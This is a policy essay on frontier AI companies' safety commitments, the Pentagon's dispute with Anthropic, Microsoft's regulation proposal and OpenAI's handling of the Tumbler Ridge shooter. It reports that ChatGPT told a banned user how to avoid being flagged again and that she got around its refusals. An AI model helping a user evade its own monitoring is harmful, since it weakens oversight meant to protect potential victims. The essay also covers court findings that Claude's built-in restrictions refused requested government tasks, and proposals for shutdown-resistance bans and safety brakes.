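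*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that version 3.0 of the company's safety framework separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it only recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers and access controls against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, but protecting model weights from theft by foreign governments is only a recommendation. It openly applies the collective action argument to costly security work and to slowing down, but doesn't use it to excuse weaker filtering of dangerous requests, the part of the framework closest to a usage policy.

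Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, think Anthropic could have promised more without much sacrifice. It could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models.

Mowshowitz claims more broadly that all the labs invest far too little in safety, even by the standard of their own interests. He thinks shifting resources to safety would bring wider use and more sales, even if it slowed technical progress a little. If so, part of what companies call a collective action problem is their own mistake about what is in their interest. But he gives no figures, and the companies know their own sales far better than he does.

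### Whether a leading company can absorb the cost

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei complains about. The company was preparing to go public, had just finished two profitable quarters in a row, and was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. A company in that position can surely pay for more reviewers, and perhaps for some safeguards that drive customers away.

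The US government ran something like a test of this argument in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Nolan reported. In September Karpf still described the company as ahead, so the suspension had not ruined it. This is weak evidence that a company can hold back alone, though, because officials also made OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, delay the full release of GPT-5.6 at about the same time. A law that bound both companies would have had a similar effect.

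Amodei has evidence from his own company that restraint puts it at a disadvantage. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that holding back an early release had real commercial consequences. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, he called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A company can use its profits to hire more reviewers, but it can't easily use them to recover a lost lead.

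A leading company can also lose less by acting first if its rivals copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the company in the lead. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He said in 2025 that rivals had copied Anthropic's safety policy within months. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

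A company has much less reason to wait for a law if it expects its rivals to copy it soon. Suppose Larkfield starts strict screening alone and its rivals follow after three months. In the first year it loses 4 (a quarter of 10 plus three-quarters of 2) and saves 3, so it is 1 worse off. In each later year it is 1 better off, assuming the customers who left come back.

But rivals are more likely to copy a practice that attracts staff than one that annoys customers. They have a strong incentive to leave strict screening to Larkfield and take the customers it turns away. Leading companies don't always accept such disadvantages either. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

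### When waiting for a law is reasonable

Companies can stretch the collective action argument to excuse almost any delay, because there is nearly always a less careful rival. A company that believes it is the most careful can conclude that the world is safer if it keeps its lead.

On September 3, 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California urged the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, with outside parties to verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not want this to replace legislation, but they expected AI to move faster than governments could.

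Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to stop developing or releasing products, because such an agreement may count as a restriction of output, which American courts usually condemn without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defense of an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. Even a lab that expected to win would face years of litigation and the possibility of paying triple damages. Felstead argues that the same worry may deter companies from testing safety jointly and sharing information.

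Amodei has therefore asked for an antitrust waiver, according to Constantin. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The companies are right that they need the government's help to slow down together. But antitrust law restricts agreements between companies, so it doesn't prevent OpenAI or Anthropic from deciding alone to review more accounts or call the police sooner.

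In March 2026, Williams and Freund argued that if collective action really is the core problem, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation "according to its own logic". Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had written that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. Williams and Freund acknowledged that the politics were difficult but thought the company was still doing less than its reasoning required. A company that loosens a promise because no law exists has a stake in whether one passes, and it can spend money and effort to help pass one.

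Anthropic's June proposal, for which Amodei promised "substantial financial backing", partly answers this criticism, but it now matters which bills the money supports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's review of laws and bills up to June 2026, reports that the strictest state bills had failed and that the more modest ones that passed mostly matched what the industry already did. Such laws would make Larkfield keep its second readings but would not make anyone adopt strict screening. They do little for a company that says it can't afford to go first, so such a company should be fighting for bills that require more than it does now.

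A company can also show that it makes this argument sincerely by making a conditional promise. The Anthropic Institute wrote in June that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The word "expect" leaves Anthropic some room to change its mind, but rivals and reporters can hold it to the offer. Larkfield could likewise announce that it will start strict screening as soon as its three largest rivals do. Its lawyers would want to check the wording against antitrust rules, but the promise would cost nothing until the rivals agreed, and after that Larkfield would gain 1 a year. If Larkfield refused, its claim that only competition was stopping it would be hard to believe.

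## The case that governments, not companies, should set the limits

Under Larkfield's conditional promise, a law would make strict rules affordable for developers. Some people think developers shouldn't be choosing such rules at all, whether or not they can afford them. They think elected governments should decide what states and citizens may do with AI, and so should take over responsibility for the limits.

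Voters can replace a government that permits too much surveillance, and judges can strike down its orders. Nobody outside OpenAI votes on its usage policy, and a court won't overturn the policy for being unwise. OpenAI's ban on gambling and Anthropic's ban on erotic chat both cover things that are legal for adults in many places. A customer who dislikes such a rule can usually find another chatbot. But if three or four companies supply all the most capable models and adopt similar policies, those policies start to work like laws that no legislature passed. Companies can also change them at will. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

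Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, has made this argument. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that Altman was surprised so many critics trusted unelected executives over officials who answer to Congress and the voters. Altman said he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, and that he would also be terrified if the government decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. He had an interest in the question because he was defending a contract with the American military that OpenAI had announced the day before.

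### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Under such a clause, the developer's usage policy adds no limits beyond the law. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which can strike targets without a person's approval.

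Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* notes that Amodei has no objection in principle to fully autonomous weapons, so better models could eventually remove the first concern. But they would make the second more pressing by making surveillance cheaper.

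The talks collapsed on February 27, 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the administration said it would label the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. Altman had said earlier that week that he supported Anthropic's position, and he later admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed".

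### What OpenAI's contract allows

OpenAI published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" and names the laws and policies that limit that use.

The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. The contract cites Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy from January 2023, and says that AI must undergo rigorous testing under realistic conditions before any use in such weapons.

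In intelligence work, the department must handle private information in line with four main authorities: the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches; the National Security Act of 1947, which set up the modern intelligence system; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which governs spying on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States; and Executive Order 12333, which sets rules for the intelligence agencies. The contract prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It also prohibits domestic police work except as allowed by law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers to enforce civilian law.

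OpenAI says it also kept several technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, so the military cannot install one on a drone. OpenAI operates and updates its own filters and won't supply a model without safety training. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the department. These measures are meant to enforce OpenAI's three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

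The filters make the lawful-use clause less of a concession than it sounds. Kahn reports that they will classify what military users type and refuse anything that seems to cross a red line, and OpenAI retains "full discretion" over them. They may therefore refuse a lawful request from the department. Anyone who objects to private companies limiting the military should object to this too. They should perhaps object more strongly than to Anthropic's exceptions, because OpenAI can change a filter after the contract is signed, whereas both sides can read a contract term before they sign it.

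On March 2, after a weekend of criticism, OpenAI announced an addition to the contract, which now forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department agreed that this covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

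Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, had said over the weekend, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets." The new wording offers some protection against that, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still allow an agency to say it was watching foreigners and collected Americans' data in the process.

OpenAI still drew blame when it relied on the law to set limits. Critics urged people to cancel ChatGPT, Claude overtook it in Apple's App Store, and protesters covered the pavement outside OpenAI's offices in chalk graffiti. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, called the extra terms "window dressing".

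### Whether citing today's law fixes the limit

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist now, so the department must follow them even if they are later relaxed. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI partly agreed, according to Kahn. He thought the contract seemed to bind the department to existing interpretations of the surveillance laws. But the department can change its policies at any time, and the published wording doesn't hold it to the current version of its weapons policy. Bullock added that nobody could judge the limits properly without the whole contract, which OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing.

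Even if Directive 3000.09 were kept in its current form, it would not give Anthropic what it asked for. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but, as The Decoder points out, doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI says its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. The Decoder replies that a drone could receive targeting decisions from a model over a network connection, without a person reviewing them.

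Anthropic's complaint about surveillance is more basic, because freezing the law doesn't help if the law never covered the practice. Amodei's example was a government buying commercial datasets and analysing them with AI, which he said was legal and "was just never useful before the era of AI". Kahn calls it a legal grey area and reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency is believed to have bought such data. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, conceded that "the devil is in the details". The March 2 addition suggests that the gap is real, since OpenAI would hardly have needed to negotiate it if the laws cited in the contract clearly covered bought data.

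OpenAI's reading of its contract is also in tension with Altman's argument. If Congress loosened the surveillance laws, the contract, as OpenAI reads it, would still require the department to follow the old ones. OpenAI would then enforce a stricter rule than elected legislators had chosen, a mild form of what Altman said terrified him.

### What a usage policy adds where the law is silent

Suppose a security agency legally buys a year of phone-location records on 200,000 people and wants to know which of them attend protests. An analyst who checks 200 people a week would need about 19 years. Larkfield's chatbot could do the work over a weekend. No legislature voted to allow this, and none had much reason to forbid it while it was too slow to be practical.

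Larkfield has no contractual ground for refusing if it has signed a lawful-use clause, but it can block the work or end the contract if its usage policy bans mass surveillance. The ban gives the 200,000 people limited protection, because the agency can go to another company and Larkfield may never find out what happens on a classified network. Mulligan had this weakness in mind when she said "usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything". Her remedy was to add filters and staff with security clearances, which a company can do while keeping the policy.

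A refusal also gives legislators time and shows them that there is something to decide. Amodei, for example, explained the trade in personal data to a CBS audience because his company had turned down a clause.

Laws on dangerous products usually set a minimum that sellers must refuse, and sellers can refuse more. An American gun shop can turn away a customer who has passed the background check. A lawful-use clause makes this minimum a maximum too, because the seller can then refuse only what the law prohibits. The democratic argument supports the minimum well, since everyone should have to obey limits set by elected officials. To justify the maximum, its supporters also have to show that the state depends so heavily on one seller that a refusal amounts to a veto.

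Anthropic's refusal was not a veto, because the Pentagon had a replacement within hours. The Decoder argued that OpenAI and Google should have set the same limits, since a joint refusal would have left the Pentagon with much less choice. But a joint refusal would also have been much closer to a veto, and an agreement among competitors on what they will sell could raise antitrust problems. Company resistance is therefore harder to justify democratically the more effective it is.

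### The two court rulings

The government took its business elsewhere, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic on August 27, calling it "illegal and baseless" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with it.

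On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation then under way. Katsas concluded that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to weigh the risks.

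The majority's reasoning about reliability is persuasive. Commanders can plan around a refusal that a supplier announces before signing, but they can't easily plan around what the opinion describes as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The same concern applies to OpenAI, whose filters can also refuse a request in the middle of an operation. The majority's point about the president's authority gives the government good reason to choose its own suppliers, but it doesn't settle whether the law should let the government analyse bought data on its own citizens.

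The courts also disagreed about motive. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for more AI regulation. If Lin is closer to the truth, a developer that publicly argues for stricter rules can lose government business for it, so calling for regulation costs more than the critics assume.

After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court for review. The surviving designation bars the military from using Claude and bars military contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with the government and those contractors.

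### Microsoft's request for a power to halt releases

On December 8, 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to take some decisions about AI away from companies, including his own. He proposed that an executive agency set safety standards for the most advanced models, much as the Food and Drug Administration vets drugs (BNN Bloomberg 2026, *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI*). He also wanted the government to be able to "halt and delay the release of a model" (ABC News 2026, *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'*). Smith had called for a licensing agency as early as 2023. In September 2026, at Trump's urging, six leading AI companies had agreed to voluntary standards that Trump called "morally binding".

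Smith gave two reasons for going further. One is the collective action argument, which led him to warn that the industry "will not save itself". The other appears in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a Microsoft white paper published the same day, which warns that some capabilities could become "too consequential to remain subject to unilateral private decision-making or control". The second reason would apply even if a single company built all the world's AI.

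Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Smith said private companies should never build AI designed to break encryption, or let AI improve itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. Smith also suggested that by 2029 or 2030 the largest concentrations of computing power might belong in a national laboratory instead of at Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business or Anthropic. The white paper proposes that Congress authorise government intervention in advance, starting with requests for information and extra testing. If those proved insufficient, officials could restrict a developer's access to computing power or place the work under stronger public control.

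### Does Microsoft follow its own proposals?

In *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, Endicott (2026) accused Microsoft of "glaring double standards" and of making it harder for smaller rivals to succeed as it had. The charge of double standards needs checking against each proposal, because Microsoft's record varies.

Microsoft already takes part in a voluntary version of the government testing it proposes. It agreed, as Google and xAI did, to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute examine its models before deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Under its own *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft still decides whether to release a model. Only Congress can give an agency legal power over that decision, but Microsoft could promise to hold back any model that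 fails the government's tests.

The framework requires Microsoft to watch its models for signs that they could help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act with advanced autonomy. This overlaps with Smith's two prohibitions, though watching for a capability is a weaker commitment than renouncing it. To prove a double standard here, a critic would have to show that Microsoft is building one of the two things Smith wants to forbid. Microsoft has a fair reason to wait for a law before adopting the suggested limits on computing power, because if it capped its own use, the work could move to another company's data centres.

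Microsoft also wants cloud companies and developers to check who their customers are, under "Know Your Customer" rules like those that banks follow. As a cloud company, it could do more of this today. Microsoft says in its white paper that it is strengthening its own prevention of misuse, which suggests that this work is unfinished. Its reviewers already read some flagged conversations on Azure, but that doesn't establish who controls the account. Strict identity checks on everyone would be expensive, as in Larkfield's case, but checking only the few who want unusually dangerous capabilities would cost much less.

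The white paper's proposals on human control are the hardest to reconcile with waiting. It calls for every AI agent to have its own identity, an accountable owner and permissions limited to its task, with an external "safety brake" for high-consequence systems. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reported that in September Microsoft published a draft code barring its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Such a code also shapes how the model behaves, whereas the white paper calls for external controls that would work even if the model misbehaved. If any of Microsoft's own high-consequence systems still lack a safety brake, competition is a poor excuse, because customers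 would seldom notice a brake.

The remaining proposals, on incident response and international cooperation, are mostly for governments to carry out. Microsoft can report its own incidents, but it can't appoint a national contact point or align two countries' testing rules.

Endicott's general charge is therefore too broad. The charge about smaller rivals doesn't fit the testing proposal well, since government testing would apply only at the "true frontier" and Microsoft wants to exempt models with published weights, to spare small developers rules they can't meet. A stronger objection is that government power to halt frontier releases may fall mostly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because Microsoft is better known for selling other developers' leading models than for building its own. Microsoft would still lose sales if officials halted an OpenAI model. The white paper also recommends that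 governments build on standards already emerging in the industry and draw on the industry's expertise from the start. Officials would keep the final authority, but anyone worried about regulatory capture has reason to watch who drafts those standards.

### Why some people distrust governments more

The Decoder grants that it is fair to ask whether private companies should have a veto over military decisions in a democracy, but argues that the American government has repeatedly shown little regard for legal limits when they become inconvenient. Under a lawful-use clause, the customer's own lawyers first judge what is lawful, often in secret. In Larkfield's case, the agency that buys the location records also employs the people who will advise it that the purchase is legal. Voters can't punish a decision they never hear about, so the democratic argument is much weaker for a classified contract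 than for a statute that Congress debated in public.

The same distrust applies to Microsoft's plan. Smith wants to give the power to an agency in the executive branch, and Lin found that this branch had punished a developer for its opinions. An official might delay a model because it failed a safety test or because its maker turned down a contract, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Amodei and Anthropic wrote limits into their proposal partly to prevent this.

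Smith has a reply to people who distrust government. In July, after officials had used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, he told Fortune (2026) that Washington was right to act on a real security concern but had found only one regulatory tool it could use. He thought the administration was in effect already regulating the most advanced AI without the tools it needed. Without a statute, officials still intervene, using powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. Hegseth's designations of Anthropic also relied on general supply chain laws. A law with published tests, stated reasons and a right of appeal would give developers more protection than they had in 2026.

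Such a law would do little about a government that uses AI in ways that are legal but should not be. A company's freedom to refuse is a weak safeguard against that, but still worth having. Neither Smith's request nor Amodei's requires removing that freedom. Congress could let an agency halt dangerous releases and restrict the mass analysis of bought data while leaving Anthropic free to turn down a contract.

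## What companies said and changed after misuse

A developer's freedom to refuse customers does little good unless the company uses it well. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia for conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

After the shooting, OpenAI was in much the same position as Larkfield after its reviewer closed the case. Critics would expect a company in that position to point to a gap in the law and leave its own rules unchanged. Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, also had to respond to misuse of their models around this time, and they responded quite differently from OpenAI.

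### The account OpenAI closed

OpenAI's software flagged the user's conversations several times in June 2025, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a McGill University memo to Canadian ministers. Human reviewers then read the conversations and decided that she had broken the usage policy. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a police referral, as O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later told the Canadian government.

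About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. The victims' lawyers claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected that advice. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI needed better criteria or training if the reviewers missed the danger, but better criteria might not have helped if managers overruled reviewers who saw it.

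The lawsuits also mention a threat to OpenAI's own staff, after which the company locked down its offices and notified the San Francisco police. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, told the civil society alliance CIVICUS that the circumstances differed but the contrast raises doubts about consistency (*AI GOVERNANCE*, 2026). A company can more easily judge a threat to its own offices because it knows the target and the address, but OpenAI could evidently call the police on its own judgement when it thought the danger was real.

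After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but the company found this account only after her name became public. Mark Follman, a journalist at the magazine Mother Jones, later read large parts of both accounts. ChatGPT had told her why the first account was flagged and suggested how to avoid another flag, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she found ways around the refusals. OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

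Banning a dangerous user does little if the company doesn't also alert the authorities. The user can quickly open another account, and nobody who could intervene in person learns of the danger.

On the day of the attack, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She also wounded dozens of people, according to Tangermann's *Sam Altman Issues Grim Apology*.

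### What OpenAI had changed before the shooting

Two weeks after the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that ministers left the meeting "disappointed" and that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach. O'Leary's letter followed two days later, on February 26.

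It said that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for police referrals "several months ago", with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. OpenAI still uses these flexible criteria, which don't require a user to have typed out a plan. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June if it discovered that account today.

The letter came 16 days after the shooting, so if "several months" is accurate, OpenAI loosened the criteria before the attack. The change must have come after June 2025, when the old threshold still applied. Nobody outside the company can date it more precisely. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about when it made the change.

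If OpenAI changed its criteria early, it deserves some credit for improving its rules without a public scandal or a law. But it would also mean that OpenAI had criteria for months under which it would have reported this user, yet didn't report her before February, even though it had already reviewed her conversations. Most likely, staff applied the new criteria only to new flags and never reopened the old cases.

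Reopening the earlier cases would probably have taken little staff time. Suppose Larkfield banned 3,000 users for violent conversations in the year before it loosened its criteria, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to reread each case. The work would take 1,000 hours, or one week for 25 people. As with second readings, Larkfield couldn't blame competition for not doing it.

In March, Solomon similarly told Sam Altman that OpenAI should review every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

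### What it changed afterwards

O'Leary's letter also included new promises. OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, periodically check its automated flagging thresholds, and direct users in distress to help in their own country. The ministers had suggested the direct contacts, which were clearly needed. Machado noted that after the shooting, OpenAI had to ask British Columbia officials for help reaching the RCMP.

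In an April 23 letter to the town, Altman apologised, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Five days later, OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety*, which mentions "structured criteria" for grading risk but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't check how they would apply to a given conversation.

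On October 30, OpenAI also changed what ChatGPT will say. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). When recent chats show warning signs, it will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI is also working to apply those stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

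These limits affect many people who will never hurt anyone, including students writing about a past attack. They will probably annoy more customers than extra police referrals would, since hardly anyone sees a referral. OpenAI adopted them without waiting for a law that would bind its rivals.

### More than 200 referrals

In the October post, OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral or fewer per million users.

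Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. Without an earlier figure, such as the number of referrals in spring 2025, readers can't tell how much difference the looser criteria made. The post also doesn't break the figure down, so readers can't tell how many of the referrals concerned planned violence.

Machado also said that readers can learn little from the total about how many credible threats OpenAI missed, how many users it wrongly reported, or what the police did afterwards. A baseline wouldn't fix that. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, which *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) calls a Community Safety Report. The report would be much more useful if it included the number of cases that reviewers considered but did not refer, because the Tumbler Ridge account was one of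 those.

### Whether OpenAI asked for a legal duty to report

In the letter, O'Leary offered to work with the Canadian government to bring industry and local groups together and develop voluntary "best practices" for police referrals, but did not ask for a law. In September, OpenAI did ask Congress for mandatory rules, including incident reports, but The Star's summary of the proposal includes no requirement that companies tell the police about dangerous users.

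The calls for a duty came from governments and academics. Eby wanted a national reporting threshold for all AI companies and said they "cannot be trusted to set their own". Canada's privacy law did not require companies to report troubling behaviour, and Solomon said bills in preparation would update that law. Owen and Hayes urged ministers to cover chatbots in a revised online harms law. In September British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that someone would be accountable for what AI does, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

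On November 18, OpenAI's lawyers asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police. OpenAI could consistently make this argument about existing law and still accept that a legislature is free to create such a duty. But it did not publicly ask Canada's legislature to create one when ministers were threatening to do so.

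Its lawyers also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. If American courts accept this argument broadly, legislators may find it harder to pass laws on what chatbots say to users in crisis. OpenAI's September proposal doesn't directly contradict the argument, because it concerned how developers test and secure their models. Still, a company that asks Congress for binding rules and then claims constitutional protection for its chatbot's conversations is asking for rules on only part of its business.

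### The lawsuits and the fight over the chats

Seven families sued OpenAI in April, and 30 more plaintiffs followed on September 2. Eby said the new plaintiffs sued because OpenAI had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On September 21, British Columbia and the local school board filed what *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a security analyst's briefing, counts as the 38th suit (Sharma, 2026).

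The province makes eight claims, starting with OpenAI's failure to warn the police. It relies on a 1976 California case, *Tarasoff*, which concerned a psychotherapist whose patient was a danger to someone else. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that a similar duty should apply because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users. OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

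The negligent undertaking claim bears most directly on usage policies. It alleges that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats, then did it carelessly. If the claim succeeds, a company's own promises could create liability that a company with no such rules would avoid. That could discourage companies from promising much, unless a law required the same of everyone. If OpenAI's motion succeeds, OpenAI will still be able to change or ignore its referral policy without owing victims anything under these claims.

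OpenAI had already tried to move the cases to British Columbia, saying they involved local police, gun laws and schools. The families answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California.

The lawsuits have also given outsiders a way to check OpenAI's account. The company gave the chats to the RCMP in response to a legal request but refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). British Columbia obtained them only by suing. OpenAI is also asking a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In early December the California judge ordered the conversations made public, over OpenAI's objection (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release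 of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

The chats will let people judge whether a careful reviewer should have seen a credible threat. The plaintiffs also need internal messages to learn why OpenAI's managers decided as they did, and they might never get them if a judge dismisses the suits early.

### The privacy argument against a broad duty to report

Some people who think OpenAI should have called the police still oppose a broad law requiring such calls. Users write about violence when working on novels, describing fears or venting anger. Real attackers are so rare that even a good system will mostly report innocent people.

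Suppose Larkfield has 10 million users and ten of them are planning an attack. With strict criteria, it reports five of the ten and wrongly reports 50 other people. With loose criteria, it reports nine of the ten and wrongly reports 1,000.

| Criteria | Attackers reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Loose | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

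Under the loose criteria, the police receive reports on four more attackers and 950 more people who planned nothing. After a school shooting, many people would accept that trade. But police officers would have to find nine attackers among 1,009 reports, and if they spend less time on each report, they may miss some of the nine.

A badly written law would push Larkfield towards the loose criteria or beyond them. If the law fines the company for missing an attacker but not for reporting a novelist, the company will report the novelist. It would probably also scan more conversations to find people to report. Some troubled users might then stop confiding in the chatbot, or switch to an unmonitored model that runs on their own computer.

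Machado adds that the errors may affect some groups more than others. Studies have found that some hate speech detectors flag African American English as offensive more often than other English, and software that looks for threats could have a similar bias. He wants legislators to set a clear threshold, require human review, send ambiguous cases to trained threat assessors, and keep a direct route for imminent danger. He also says that users should know when a company may share their conversations, and that people it wrongly reports should have some redress.

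The objection is therefore strongest against a vague duty to report, but it also applies to voluntary criteria. When OpenAI loosened its reporting criteria, it accepted that more users would be wrongly reported, and no legislature debated how many wrong reports were acceptable. Gizmodo's earlier article *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* had told users only that reviewers could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. A narrow law with rights for wrongly reported users would protect privacy better than a flexible policy that a company applies in private.

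British Columbia is suing OpenAI for keeping the conversations from the police, while the province's independent privacy commissioner is investigating how the company handled personal information.

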